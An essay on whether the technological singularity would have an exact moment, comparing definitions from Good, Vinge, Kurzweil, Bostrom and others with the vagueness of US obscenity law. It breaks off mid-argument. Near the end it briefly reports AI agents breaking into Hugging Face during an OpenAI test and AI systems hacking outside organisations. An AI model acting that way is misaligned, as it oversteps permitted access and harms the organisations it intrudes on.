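# Does the technological singularity have an identifiable moment?

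## What the singularity is and what it would mean for it to have a moment

The technological singularity is a hypothesised transition in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast for humans to predict or control. Mathematicians and computer scientists developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, and science fiction and popular books brought it to a wide public. Definitions differ, and a number of prominent technologists doubt that it will ever happen, but most accounts describe it as an event, a point or a threshold that would occur at a particular time. Whether it could have an identifiable moment is a separate question from whether it will happen, just as one can ask what would count as the first day of a war that may never break out.

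### Where the word comes from

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological change goes back to a private conversation between the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his friend John von Neumann. In his memoir of von Neumann, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled that they had discussed the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing, since he put quotation marks around von Neumann's preceding remark but not around this one. He did not say which of them chose the word "singularity", and he did not mention intelligent machines.

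The idea of a technological singularity is older than the term. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) finds it in the work of the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated a general "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The statistician I. J. Good introduced intelligent machines to the discussion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such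 machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. But an explosion follows only if each improvement makes the next one easy enough to find. If the difficulty of the work rises faster than the skill of the machines, improvement slows down.

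Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, applied the word "singularity" to Good's machine. Good himself never used the word. Vinge's own bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists a short opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) reprints the central passage, in which Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will have reached "a kind of singularity", a transition as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

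Ten years later he set the idea out at length for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. Within thirty years, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and he expected the human era to end shortly afterwards. He would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, a range that Vinge (2010) still stood by in the notes for a later talk. He saw four ways in which it might come about:

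- Engineers might build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman mind.
- The interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

Greater minds would then speed up progress, including progress in making still greater minds. Vinge thought the best parallel was the rise of humans among the animals. People can test solutions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, which has to test them in the world. He thought governments could not prevent the next such step, because every advance in automation gives an advantage to whoever has it, and a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first. He did allow that the step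 might never happen. Hardware might level off because nobody could automate its design, and then no greater mind would emerge.

In 1993, Vinge described the singularity in terms that suggest a moment, calling it an "event" and "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted by Elon University, he explained the name by saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) still wrote of "events beyond this event".

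Vinge's four routes don't all fit that vocabulary equally well. A computer that wakes up suggests a date. The route through interfaces ends when users "may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent", a judgement over which people could differ for years. Vinge remarked that in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence, yet he did not place the singularity in that year.

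The inventor Ray Kurzweil then popularized the term with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His definition, as Danaylov quotes it, describes the singularity as "a future period", rather than a point, in which technological change is so rapid and its impact so deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil nevertheless gave it a year, 2045.

### What a singularity is in mathematics and in physics

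In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving as it does nearby. The function 1/x has one at x = 0, because its values grow without limit as x approaches zero and it has no value at zero. The absolute value of x is finite everywhere, but its graph has a corner at zero, where it has no definite slope, and mathematicians can count that as a singularity too.

In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge used this broader sense, describing the mathematical singularity as a place where some regularity is lost and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". Ulam's phrase, "essential singularity", is narrower if he meant it technically. In mathematics, it is a point near which a function of complex numbers neither approaches a single value nor tends to infinity.

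In the theory of gravity, a singularity is the place inside a black hole where the curvature of space-time becomes infinite. Physicists can take this infinity as a sign that the equations have failed or as a description of something real. In an exchange of letters in *Science News*, Aranoff calls the singularity a division by zero, which makes the solution invalid, while Castelvecchi describes a region where curvature becomes "infinitely sharp". The event horizon is the surface that surrounds the singularity. *Introducing the black hole* (Ruffini and Wheeler, 1971) describes it as a critical surface: once an observer has crossed it, no force can hold him back, and the final collapse follows a finite time later. In 1983 Vinge compared the technological singularity to the centre of a black hole, but many later writers have preferred to compare it to the horizon.

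In these textbook cases the location is exact. Zero is a single number, and the equations for an idealised black hole put its horizon at a definite radius. Applying the word to history implies a similarly exact moment, but neither Ulam's sentence nor Good's argument shows that there will be one.

### Four questions that run together

Someone who claims that the singularity has a moment, or that it has none, may be talking about any of four questions: whether there is a sharp boundary, whether anyone could know when the world crossed it, whether the change is fast, and whether the people who disagree are measuring the same thing. Answering one of them settles much less about the others than it seems to.

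A boundary is sharp if every moment falls either before it or after it, with no borderline cases. A word is vague if it has borderline cases that neither the facts nor the word's meaning seems to settle. "Tall" is a common example. Someone may know a man's height to the millimetre and still be unable to say whether he is tall, and measuring him more precisely would not help.

A gradual change can still cross a sharp boundary. A child grows up gradually, and her parents will not notice a difference from one day to the next. Yet where the age of majority is eighteen, she legally becomes an adult at a particular moment, because lawmakers picked one quantity, the time since her birth, and one exact value of it. Over the same years she also grows up in the ordinary sense, slowly gaining judgement and independence, but that boundary is vague and has no such moment.

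A change can also be fast and still have no exact starting moment. A riot can turn a quiet street into a row of burning cars within ten minutes. Somebody shouts, the crowd pushes forward, and a bottle breaks, then a shop window. Timestamped video would show to the second when each of these happened, but a jury watching it could still find no exact second at which the riot began.

So smooth progress in AI does not show that the singularity lacks a moment. A quantity that rises continuously past an exact threshold reaches it at an exact time, however slowly it rises. A sudden rush of progress would not show that the singularity has a moment either, since the rush might lack one, as the riot did.

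A boundary can be sharp even if nobody notices when it is crossed. A river in flood reaches its highest level at some instant, but a person on the bank learns this only once the water has begun to fall. A species dies out when its last member dies, but usually nobody is there to see it, and the date may never be known. Vinge expected the singularity to be like the flood, which can be dated afterwards, or to be more abrupt. He thought the trigger would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, and imagined them protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters. They could still find the hour in the laboratory's log, even though they had not foreseen the event.

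People can also disagree about when something happened because they measure it differently. Suppose two historians dispute the year in which one city outgrew another. The first counts residents inside the city limits, and the second counts everyone in the built-up area. Each has an exact answer, though the answers may be decades apart, and the dispute ends once they notice that they are using one phrase for two things. Disputes about the singularity can easily arise in the same way, since Fisher and Severini cite a count of nine overlapping theories of what the process is. If one person means the first machine to outthink every human and another means the loss of the ability to predict, they could give different dates and both be right. Settling on one measure would remove this confusion, but that measure might itself be vague.

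In his 2005 talk, Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, which is very short, from a soft one, which takes years, "perhaps even with the exact beginning and end points a matter of debate". People could debate the beginning for several reasons that are easily confused. The soft takeoff might have no exact beginning, it might have one that the surviving evidence doesn't reveal, or the debaters might be tracking different quantities, each with its own beginning. A long transition makes all of these more likely but doesn't guarantee any of them.

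### The positions

On one of the two main views, the singularity would be an identifiable event that separates the world before from the world after, and people could date it, at least afterwards. Good leaned this way, since an argument about the *first* ultraintelligent machine needs a line between that machine and the one built just before it. His definition gives only part of that line. "All the intellectual activities" is strict, because a machine that falls short in a single activity does not qualify, but "far surpass" has no number attached. In a long series of machines, each slightly better than the last, some would surpass the cleverest people by a margin that only some readers would call far. A defender of this view can answer that the vagueness does not matter if engineers happen to skip the doubtful cases. If one model clearly fell short and its successor clearly qualified, the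 event could be dated to the successor.

The competing view is that the singularity would be a gradual change with no exact boundary. Some years would clearly fall before it and others clearly after it, but for a period in between, "the singularity has happened" would be neither clearly true nor clearly false. Kurzweil's "period" and Vinge's soft takeoff allow for this view without stating it. Its defenders must show both that the world would pass through the unclear period in small steps and that the word "singularity" has borderline cases. Charts of steady progress are relevant only to the first claim.

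A third position, between these two, is that the boundary is sharp but nobody can detect it. On this view, there is a last moment before the singularity and a first moment after, as there is when a species dies out unobserved, but no available evidence can identify them. People who hold this view agree with the first camp about the facts and with the second about how little anyone could say. They need to explain why the boundary falls where it does, given that no one has drawn it there and no instrument registers it.

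The difference matters in practice when somebody announces a date, as when the head of a company declares that the singularity began last Tuesday. If the singularity is an identifiable event, the declaration is true or false and evidence can decide which. If the boundary is sharp but undetectable, the declaration is still true or false, but the speaker cannot have had good grounds for naming so exact a day. If there is no exact boundary, "last Tuesday" is at best a decision about where to draw a line, which may be reasonable or unreasonable. Even then, some statements about timing are plainly true, such as that the singularity had not begun by 1950.

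## What each definition would count as the moment

Different definitions of the singularity identify different events as its start, and some identify no event. The start could be when a laboratory switches on a machine that can outthink everyone alive, when the world's computing power passes a chosen figure, or when forecasters can no longer say anything useful about the following year. Nobody can check a claim that the singularity began on a particular date without knowing which event the claim refers to.

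### Definitions with several parts

In a 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom found at least three separate ideas behind the word "singularity": verticality (technology starts to develop extremely fast), superintelligence (someone creates minds greater than human ones) and unpredictability (nobody can know beforehand what the world will be like afterwards). Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. If progress became extremely fast and superintelligent machines existed, but the future turned out to be fairly predictable, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or one that Vinge had misdescribed. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people do not misunderstand each other.

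The choice of definition can change the date. Suppose a laboratory builds the first superintelligent machine in 2040, technological progress speeds up dramatically only in 2048, and forecasters predict events reasonably well throughout. Someone who defines the singularity as the arrival of superintelligence will date it to 2040, while someone who defines it as the dramatic speed-up will date it to 2048. Someone who defines it as the point when the future becomes unpredictable will say it hasn't happened.

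Verticality also needs a figure for "extremely fast", and Bostrom gave none. He thought advanced nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule, would make progress very fast by today's standards. But he did not think this would amount to a singularity without superintelligence, because the design work would still take several years. So his threshold was somewhere above "very fast".

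One approach requires acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence together. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) concluded that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century includes all three. Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in some quantity, such as computing power per dollar. Discontinuity is a turning point in history, past which people cannot foresee events. Superintelligence, in Eden's usage, is intelligence so far beyond ours that IQ tests no longer measure anything useful. He allowed the turning point to last from a few hours to several decades. An earlier overview, *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012), also left the duration open, describing the singularity as "an event or phase".

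On a definition with three requirements, the singularity arrives only when the last is met, and it never arrives if one of them fails. Eden discusses a critic, the physicist Eric Chaisson, for whom one does fail. Chaisson traces the rate at which energy flows through each unit of a system's mass, from galaxies through living things to aeroplanes. He accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence, but he sees no reason to treat it as more important on a cosmic scale than earlier steps in complexity. If Chaisson is right, machines could far outthink people by 2045 without there being a singularity in Eden's sense. Anyone who equates the singularity with superintelligence would say that it had happened, so people using the two definitions could disagree even if they agreed about what the machines could do.

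The futurist John Smart defined the singularity by three developments that he expected to arrive close together. In a definition that Danaylov reprints, Smart wrote that technology will become fully autonomous in its development, or surpass humans in mental complexity, or improve itself almost instantaneously, "or if only one of these at first, soon after all of the above". Historians could ignore gaps of a few weeks. But if the developments arrive twenty years apart, Smart's definition gives three possible dates and no way to choose between them.

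### Which meanings come with a date

By 2009 the list of meanings had grown, and Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) identified nine in the literature. He also noted that writers were confused about whether the important thing was the singularity's "point/eventlike character", its uniqueness in history, or the longer process around it. This matters for dating the singularity because several of the nine meanings describe a process without an event.

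Some definitions describe a trend, which has no date unless somebody chooses a point on it. Accelerating change is the clearest example. Self-improving technology is another, since it means only that better technology helps people develop still better technology. It has no recent beginning, because blacksmiths have long used hammers to make better hammers. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, seems to choose a point in another definition that Danaylov reprints. He puts the singularity where the next five minutes bring more change than the last million years. His definition gives two exact lengths of time but no unit of change, so nobody could work out which five minutes he means.

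Under two more of Sandberg's meanings, an observer would look for a particular machine. For an intelligence explosion, it would be a system that starts a strong feedback loop of improvement. For the emergence of superintelligence, it would be the first system to qualify as superintelligent. These need not be the same system, since a program might become excellent at designing AI while remaining poor at diplomacy. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom's examples are social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. Examiners could start with that list, but "much" is as vague as Good's "far", and "practically every" doesn't specify how many fields a system could fall short in and still qualify.

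A phase transition, another of the nine, is a shift to a new form of organisation, as when single cells joined to form animals or when artificial minds succeed humanity. In the 1990s, Sandberg used the name "transcension" for a related idea, in which people transform themselves completely through augmentation or by uploading their minds to computers. Neither idea points to a particular day, since a population could spend a century partly augmented. The economist Robin Hanson's history of economic growth, which Sandberg counts as a series of phase transitions, shows how loose the timing can be. Hanson found that the economy moved between its main eras in less time than the older economy had needed to double in size, which means less than 909 years for the change from farming to industry.

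The singularity might be easier to date if it is defined as a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection makes the world both more productive and less stable until a crisis forces it to work differently. Crises such as stock market crashes often have dates. But this crisis need not involve any intelligent machine, so many people would not call it the singularity.

The inflexion point has an exact mathematical definition. If technology follows an S-shaped curve, it grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling, and the inflexion point is where growth is fastest. On the standard version of the curve, this comes exactly halfway to the ceiling. People would recognise it only afterwards. Sandberg describes a study in which D. J. LePoire fitted such curves to the history of physics and put the midpoint at 1925, so by this definition the singularity in physics would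 have happened about a century ago.

Of the remaining two meanings, infinite progress would have an exact date, the time at which some quantity becomes infinite, but Sandberg found few people, if any, who thought it plausible. A prediction horizon, beyond which nobody can foresee events, has no single date unless all prediction becomes impossible for everyone at the same time. For example, astronomers could still predict eclipses after economists became unable to predict wages.

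Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, sorted most of this material into three schools of thought in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a post for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). The schools are accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Each has a modest core claim, and the core claims support one another. Technology does feed on itself, smarter minds would make the future stranger, and they could also help to make still smarter minds. But each school also has a strong claim, and these tend to conflict:

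- **Accelerating change:** technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict when it will cross important thresholds.
- **Event horizon:** to know what a superhuman mind would do, one would have to be at least as smart, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable.
- **Intelligence explosion:** each improvement in intelligence triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and progress soon outruns the old curves.

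The definitions conflict over how to read Kurzweil's dates. He told an interviewer, in Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, sixteen years before the singularity. On the strong version of accelerating change, progress continues along a smooth curve through those sixteen years. On the strong version of the intelligence explosion, progress would depart from that curve, and anything Kurzweil expected for 2045 would probably come much sooner. On the event horizon view, the important moment is the creation of the first smarter-than-human mind, and detailed forecasts for 2045 are worthless because they try to predict what such a mind would do.

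Yudkowsky also objected to defining the singularity as the inflexion point. He asked what made that point interesting apart from its definition, and what followed from reaching it. The same questions apply to any chosen threshold, including the one used to date the singularity to 2045.

### How Kurzweil reached 2045

In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) first describes the singularity as the point at which progress becomes too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow. Asked when this will occur, he gives the year 2045 and a different test. The nonbiological intelligence created in that year, he writes, will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He does not explain why people would be unable to follow progress once machines reached that level.

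The billion comes from arithmetic about hardware. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs it from his book, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. A human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Rounding the population up to ten billion gives 10²⁶ for all of humanity.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 of hardware will perform about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. If the world spends a trillion dollars on computing each year, the hardware it buys in one year will match all human brains together.
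3. Kurzweil does not count this as the singularity, because it is not yet a profound enough expansion of intelligence.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. A trillion dollars will then buy 10³⁵, which is a billion times the figure for humanity.

The curve gives a definite date once someone has chosen a ratio and a way to measure it, but it gives no reason to choose a billion. AI Impacts makes this objection, saying it is unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not already be a profound and disruptive transformation if those of the mid-2040s would be. A billion might make sense as an upper limit, a level by which something dramatic should surely have happened, but it would then show only that the singularity comes by 2045, not when.

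If Kurzweil had chosen ten billion instead, the singularity would move from 2045 to 2048. He says that the power of information technology doubles about every year, and a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he gives a range of 11 to 13 months for each doubling, which makes the delay between 3.0 and 3.6 years.

The hardware figures in his book imply a shorter delay. To go from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 between about 2031 and 2045, hardware would have to improve tenfold about every year and a half, doubling every five or six months. Kurzweil holds that exponential growth is speeding up, and he expects a millionfold gain in twenty years but a billionfold gain in twenty-five. At the rate his figures imply, a ratio of ten billion would move the singularity only to late 2046. If hardware kept doubling once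 a year from 2031, it would not reach even the billionfold ratio until about 2061. The date therefore depends far more on his assumption about growth than on a tenfold increase in the ratio.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on his choice of a billion as the ratio. A ratio of one, at which each year's new machines match all of humanity, is also a natural place to draw the line, and on his own figures the world reaches it in the early 2030s. Going from one to a billion takes about fourteen years even on his fastest curve, so the date can't be defended by saying that every reasonable ratio falls within a few years of 2045.

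Kurzweil has also changed what he measures, while keeping the year at 2045. In 2005 he compared new machines with all of humanity. In his 2017 interview with Futurism, he described the singularity as the point when people multiply their own effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The publisher's description of his 2024 sequel still gives 2045, but with only a millionfold gain. Publishers' blurbs are often loosely worded, so the smaller number may not reflect a considered revision. Still, a gain a thousand times smaller should arrive five to ten years earlier if it follows the same curve, so the unchanged date does not seem to follow from any one rule.

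### Passing human intelligence or reaching infinity

The economist Ihor Kendiukhov tried to remove the ambiguity by defining two kinds of singularity in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020). In a weak singularity, machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. In a strong singularity, machine intelligence approaches infinity in a finite time.

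The weak definition needs a common scale for machines and people. Kendiukhov used computing speed, which he admitted was a crude measure. The leading supercomputer he considered ran at about 10¹⁷ operations per second, and the median estimate he cites for the brain is 10¹⁹, a hundred times more. If processors double in speed every eighteen months, machines close that gap in about ten years. A tenfold error in the estimate shifts the date by just under five years, so he considered the result robust.

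However, the estimates he cites for the brain range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second, a factor of more than 10¹¹. By the same arithmetic, the weak singularity comes soon after 2000 at the low end and around 2060 at the high end. So even people who accept his scale and his growth rate could place the event almost sixty years apart, and some would have to say it happened well before he wrote his paper.

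The strong definition is meant to end such disputes. If machine intelligence became infinite, it would pass every finite threshold on the way, so nobody would need to argue about which one counts. In Kendiukhov's example, infinity comes about two years after machines match people, because from then on the machines do the engineering and each gain speeds up the next. The curve is so steep that the exact ratio hardly matters. By my reading of the model's equation, machines would go from a billion times a given level to ten billion times that level in less than a tenth of a second, whereas Kurzweil's annual doubling would take more than three years.

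However, as Kendiukhov acknowledges, physical limits prevent any real machine from following the curve to its end. A strong singularity's date is therefore when the curve would reach infinity, and real growth must leave the curve before then. Observers who want to date what actually happened will again have to choose a finite threshold.

### The definitions side by side

| Definition | What an observer would measure | Does it yield a date? | What would be borderline |
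|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | The pace of technical progress | Only if someone picks a point on the trend | Any stretch of the trend that is fast, but perhaps not fast enough |
| Kurzweil's 2045 rule | Computing power added each year, compared with all human brains | Yes, once someone fixes the ratio | Years that qualify on one estimate of the brain but not on another |
| Intelligence explosion | How much further improvement each improvement causes | Possibly, for the start of the loop | Systems that improve their successors with human help |
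| Superintelligence | Performance against the best humans, field by field | Yes, if one system clearly qualifies and all earlier ones clearly fail | Systems that are slightly better in most fields |
| Weak singularity | Machine and human intelligence on one scale | Yes, for a given scale | Systems that are ahead on some scales and behind on others |
| Strong singularity | Growth of machine intelligence towards infinity | Only inside the model | Nothing, since no real system gets there |
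| Prediction horizon | The success of forecasts | A different date for each kind of forecast | Years in which some forecasts work and others fail |
| Phase transition or transcension | How minds and societies are organised | Usually an era | Partly augmented people |
| Complexity disaster | The breakdown of a highly connected system | Often | A slump that may or may not be the crisis |
| Inflexion point | The rate of growth | Yes, but only afterwards | A slowdown that may be temporary |
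| Eden's combination | Acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence | Yes, if all three arrive and the last one has a date | A case that is doubtful on any of the three |

### A system with uneven abilities

Imagine a system that proves theorems no mathematician can prove but is poor at learning on the job. An insurance company uses it in the claims department, and it does tolerably well on its first day. Six months later, after hundreds of corrections from staff, it still makes the same mistakes it made on the first day, whereas a new graduate would have stopped making them within weeks.

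This system is not an ultraintelligent machine in Good's sense, because he required such a machine to far surpass people in all intellectual activities, and learning a job is one of them. Bostrom's "practically every field" is harder to apply, because learning on the job is an ability people use in nearly all fields, not a field itself. One could excuse the weakness as an exception if the system knows so much from the start that it still outperforms experienced chemists and lawyers. But if most work depends on learning on the job, the weakness would leave the system behind people in almost every field.

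Whether the mathematical system brings about a weak singularity depends on how the examiner combines its results. An average can hide large differences between abilities. In *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (2019), Lara, Lizcano and colleagues estimated the chance of achieving AGI by assigning probabilities to nine abilities, based on AI's successes up to then, such as its victories at chess and Go. Problem solving came out at more than 0.9999, while initiative in finding interesting problems stayed at 0.5, the value they gave to abilities for which they had no evidence. The average of all nine was 0.83, and they warned that it did not give a date. The figures are probabilities based on subjective starting values and do not measure skill. But an examiner who averaged test scores in the same way could declare that the system had passed human intelligence despite its failures at the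 insurance company.

Other definitions give mixed answers or none. An intelligence explosion depends on whether the system can improve AI. Its mathematics might produce better algorithms, but it would struggle with research that requires remembering which experiments failed last month. Under the prediction horizon definition, nobody could foresee its next proof, but its colleagues could predict exactly which claim forms it would get wrong. Kurzweil's ratio doesn't apply here, because it is based on calculations per second, regardless of what the machines use them for.

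Suppose the developers improve the system's learning slightly every month, until it picks up new work faster than any person. An examiner who follows Good has to wait until then, and must also decide in which month the system's lead became large enough to count as "far surpass". An examiner who averages scores may have announced the singularity years earlier, while the system was still repeating the mistakes it made on its first day in the claims department.

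## The comparison with the line between art and obscenity

Two examiners could watch the claims department's system improve month by month, see the same test results, and still disagree about when it passed human intelligence. American judges have long had a similar problem with books and films. They can tell obvious art from obvious obscenity, but they have struggled to define the difference and have disagreed about many of the works in between.

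In jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, the writer asks a friend what AGI is, and he dismisses the question as semantic. "We'll know AGI when we see it," he says, comparing it to "that court case about obscenity". He means that nobody needs a definition. But the comparison can also support a more ambitious argument about the singularity. On this argument, the world after the singularity would really differ from the world before it, as obscenity differs from art, but nobody could identify the moment of change because there would be none.

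### What the courts decided

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and of the press. In the 1950s a jury convicted Samuel Roth, a New York publisher, of sending obscene circulars and an obscene book through the mail, and he argued that the amendment protected him. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Roth v. United States* (1957), where Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that the Constitution does not protect obscenity. After that, it mattered a great deal where the line between obscenity and protected speech fell, because a bookseller could go to prison for crossing it.

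Brennan also replaced the test that some American courts had taken from an English case of 1868, *Regina v. Hicklin*, which let them condemn a book for isolated passages that might corrupt the most susceptible readers. He told courts to ask whether the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the dominant theme of the material, taken as a whole, appeals to "prurient interest", meaning roughly a shameful or morbid interest in sex. He answered the complaint that such laws were too vague by saying that a law can be clear enough to enforce even if some marginal cases are hard to decide.

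*Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964) concerned Louis Malle's film *The Lovers*, in which a woman bored with her marriage leaves her husband and family for a young archaeologist. The state of Ohio objected to a love scene in the last reel. Critics had disagreed about the film, though at least two prominent ones ranked it among the best of its year. An Ohio court fined Nico Jacobellis $2,500 for showing it at the cinema he managed in Cleveland Heights. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction by six votes to three, but no opinion had the support of more than two justices.

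Justice Potter Stewart wrote one of those opinions, for himself alone. He thought that criminal law could reach only hard-core pornography. He declined to define it further and doubted he could ever do so intelligibly. "I know it when I see it," he wrote, and he added that this film was not it. He claimed only that this particular film was clearly not hard-core pornography, and he didn't need to know exactly where the line between art and obscenity was to say so. People often quote the sentence as if he had claimed to be able to find that line.

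Over the next few years the Court often reversed obscenity convictions when at least five justices, each applying his own test, thought the material was protected. The justices agreed that particular works were lawful without agreeing on what made them so. Brennan later counted 31 cases the Court had resolved this way.

A majority settled on a new test in *Miller v. California* (1973), after Marvin Miller had mailed out unsolicited brochures for sexually explicit books and a restaurant manager in Newport Beach had opened an envelope of them in front of his mother. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a work is obscene only if it meets all three of these conditions:

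- The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to prurient interest.
- The work shows or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines.
- The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Burger held that jurors did not have to apply a single national standard. He saw no reason why people in Maine or Mississippi should have to accept what people in Las Vegas or New York would tolerate. Four justices dissented, including Brennan, who had written the *Roth* test. In a companion case decided the same day, *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton*, he concluded that sixteen years of attempts to define obscenity had failed, and that no available wording could tell people clearly enough what the law forbade.

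### The argument by its premises

Applied to the singularity, the argument runs as follows:

1. There are clear cases on both sides: states of the world that plainly come before the singularity and states that plainly come after it.
2. No single feature marks the change from one to the other.
3. In the cases between, competent judges who know the facts disagree.
4. So there is no moment to find, although there is a real difference.

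The world of 1950 was clearly before the singularity. It had a handful of computers, all of which did what their operators told them to do. One can also imagine a world in which machines carry out all research, new technology is obsolete within days, and no human can follow the reasons for anything important. Most definitions would put that world after the singularity.

The justices had seen plenty of films, both obscene and not, but nobody has seen a world after the singularity. And if Vinge is right that people cannot understand such a world, it may seem odd to claim that they could recognise a clear example of it. A defender can reply that recognising a change takes far less than understanding it. A medieval farmer could not have described a modern airport, but if set down in one, he would have known within a minute that he had left his own century.

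The claim that no single feature marks the change fits obscenity well. Nudity alone does not make a work obscene, since many museum statues are nude. Neither does explicit detail, which medical textbooks contain, nor the wish to arouse, which is common in love poetry. The people who said in 2026 that the singularity had begun also relied on different features. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that Musk pointed to AI systems that had hacked into outside organisations and solved open mathematical problems. In Kahn's *Welcome to the singularity* (2026), the payments company Stripe bases its case on a surge in new businesses, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, talks about the pace of science.

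However, a change can involve several features and still happen at an exact time. Suppose a country pays a pension to anyone who is at least 65 and has paid contributions for 35 years. Neither feature alone makes someone eligible, but everyone who qualifies does so on a particular day. Eden's three-part definition of the singularity works the same way if each part has an exact date. So the argument needs the stronger premise that there is no exact combination of features either.

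The *Miller* test shows that combining requirements does not always make a test exact. Like the pension rules, Burger's test requires every condition to be met, but each condition contains a word that calls for judgement, such as "average", "patently" or "serious". A jury has three questions to answer instead of one, and a work can be borderline on any of them. Definitions of the singularity contain similar words, including Good's "far surpass" and Bostrom's "much smarter", and adding requirements would not make them exact unless someone also replaced these words with figures.

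### Whether competent judges disagree

Disagreement over whether a film is obscene is good evidence of a vague boundary only if the people judging it know the same facts and mean the same thing by "obscene". If one of them has not seen the film, or is applying a different law, their disagreement is not evidence that the boundary is vague.

*Jacobellis* is a weaker example than it seems. The justices all considered the same film, but several of them disagreed about the law rather than about the love scene in its last reel. Hugo Black and William O. Douglas thought the First Amendment forbade convicting anyone for showing a film, so the film's content hardly mattered to them. Chief Justice Earl Warren, in dissent, wanted the Court to leave more of the judgement to local courts, and John Marshall Harlan thought states should have more freedom than the federal government to ban such material.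 These disagreements would have remained even if "obscene" had an exact definition.

The public disagreement of 2026 has the same weakness. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast on 25 July that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Less than a week later, experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) answered no, arguing that AI cannot yet learn as it goes along or make itself smarter. Altman might accept their point about learning and still think the singularity has begun, if he means something else by it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complains that, as far as he knows, none of the executives who make the claim has defined the term.

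Marcus therefore tries several definitions and finds that none of them fits the present. They are an age of abundance, technology that grows beyond human control, the merging of people with machines, a future that nobody can foresee, and Good's ultraintelligent machine. A real test of the premise would be to compare each of his verdicts with that of someone who used the same definition and reached the opposite answer. On the loss of control, for example, Marcus says that people can still switch the systems off. Someone who disagreed could point to the AI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. Marcus has considered that case and is not persuaded, because a person at OpenAI launched the exercise and had left the ordinary safeguards off.

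That dispute comes closer to what the argument requires. Both sides know roughly what happened but disagree about whether it amounts to technology "beyond human control". An investigation of the safeguards might still change one side's mind, though. The disagreement would be evidence of vagueness only if it continued after they had settled every question about what the system did and what its operators could have done to stop it.

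Some of the judges also have a stake in the answer. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that Musk and the AI companies were "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". A court would not let a judge hear *The Lovers* case if he owned shares in the film's distributor. A commercial interest doesn't make Altman wrong, and a sceptic can have a reputation to protect. But when the two sides' interests differ this much, those interests may explain the disagreement better than the vagueness of the word "singularity" does.

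Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, gave the answer that best fits a vague boundary when he said that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". Foothills have no exact lower edge, and people can argue about whether they are part of the mountain. Someone who thought 2026 was neither clearly before the singularity nor clearly after it might well choose this image, although Hassabis may have meant only that the singularity was close.

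### From disagreement to no moment

Even if the premises are true, two things could stop the conclusion from following.

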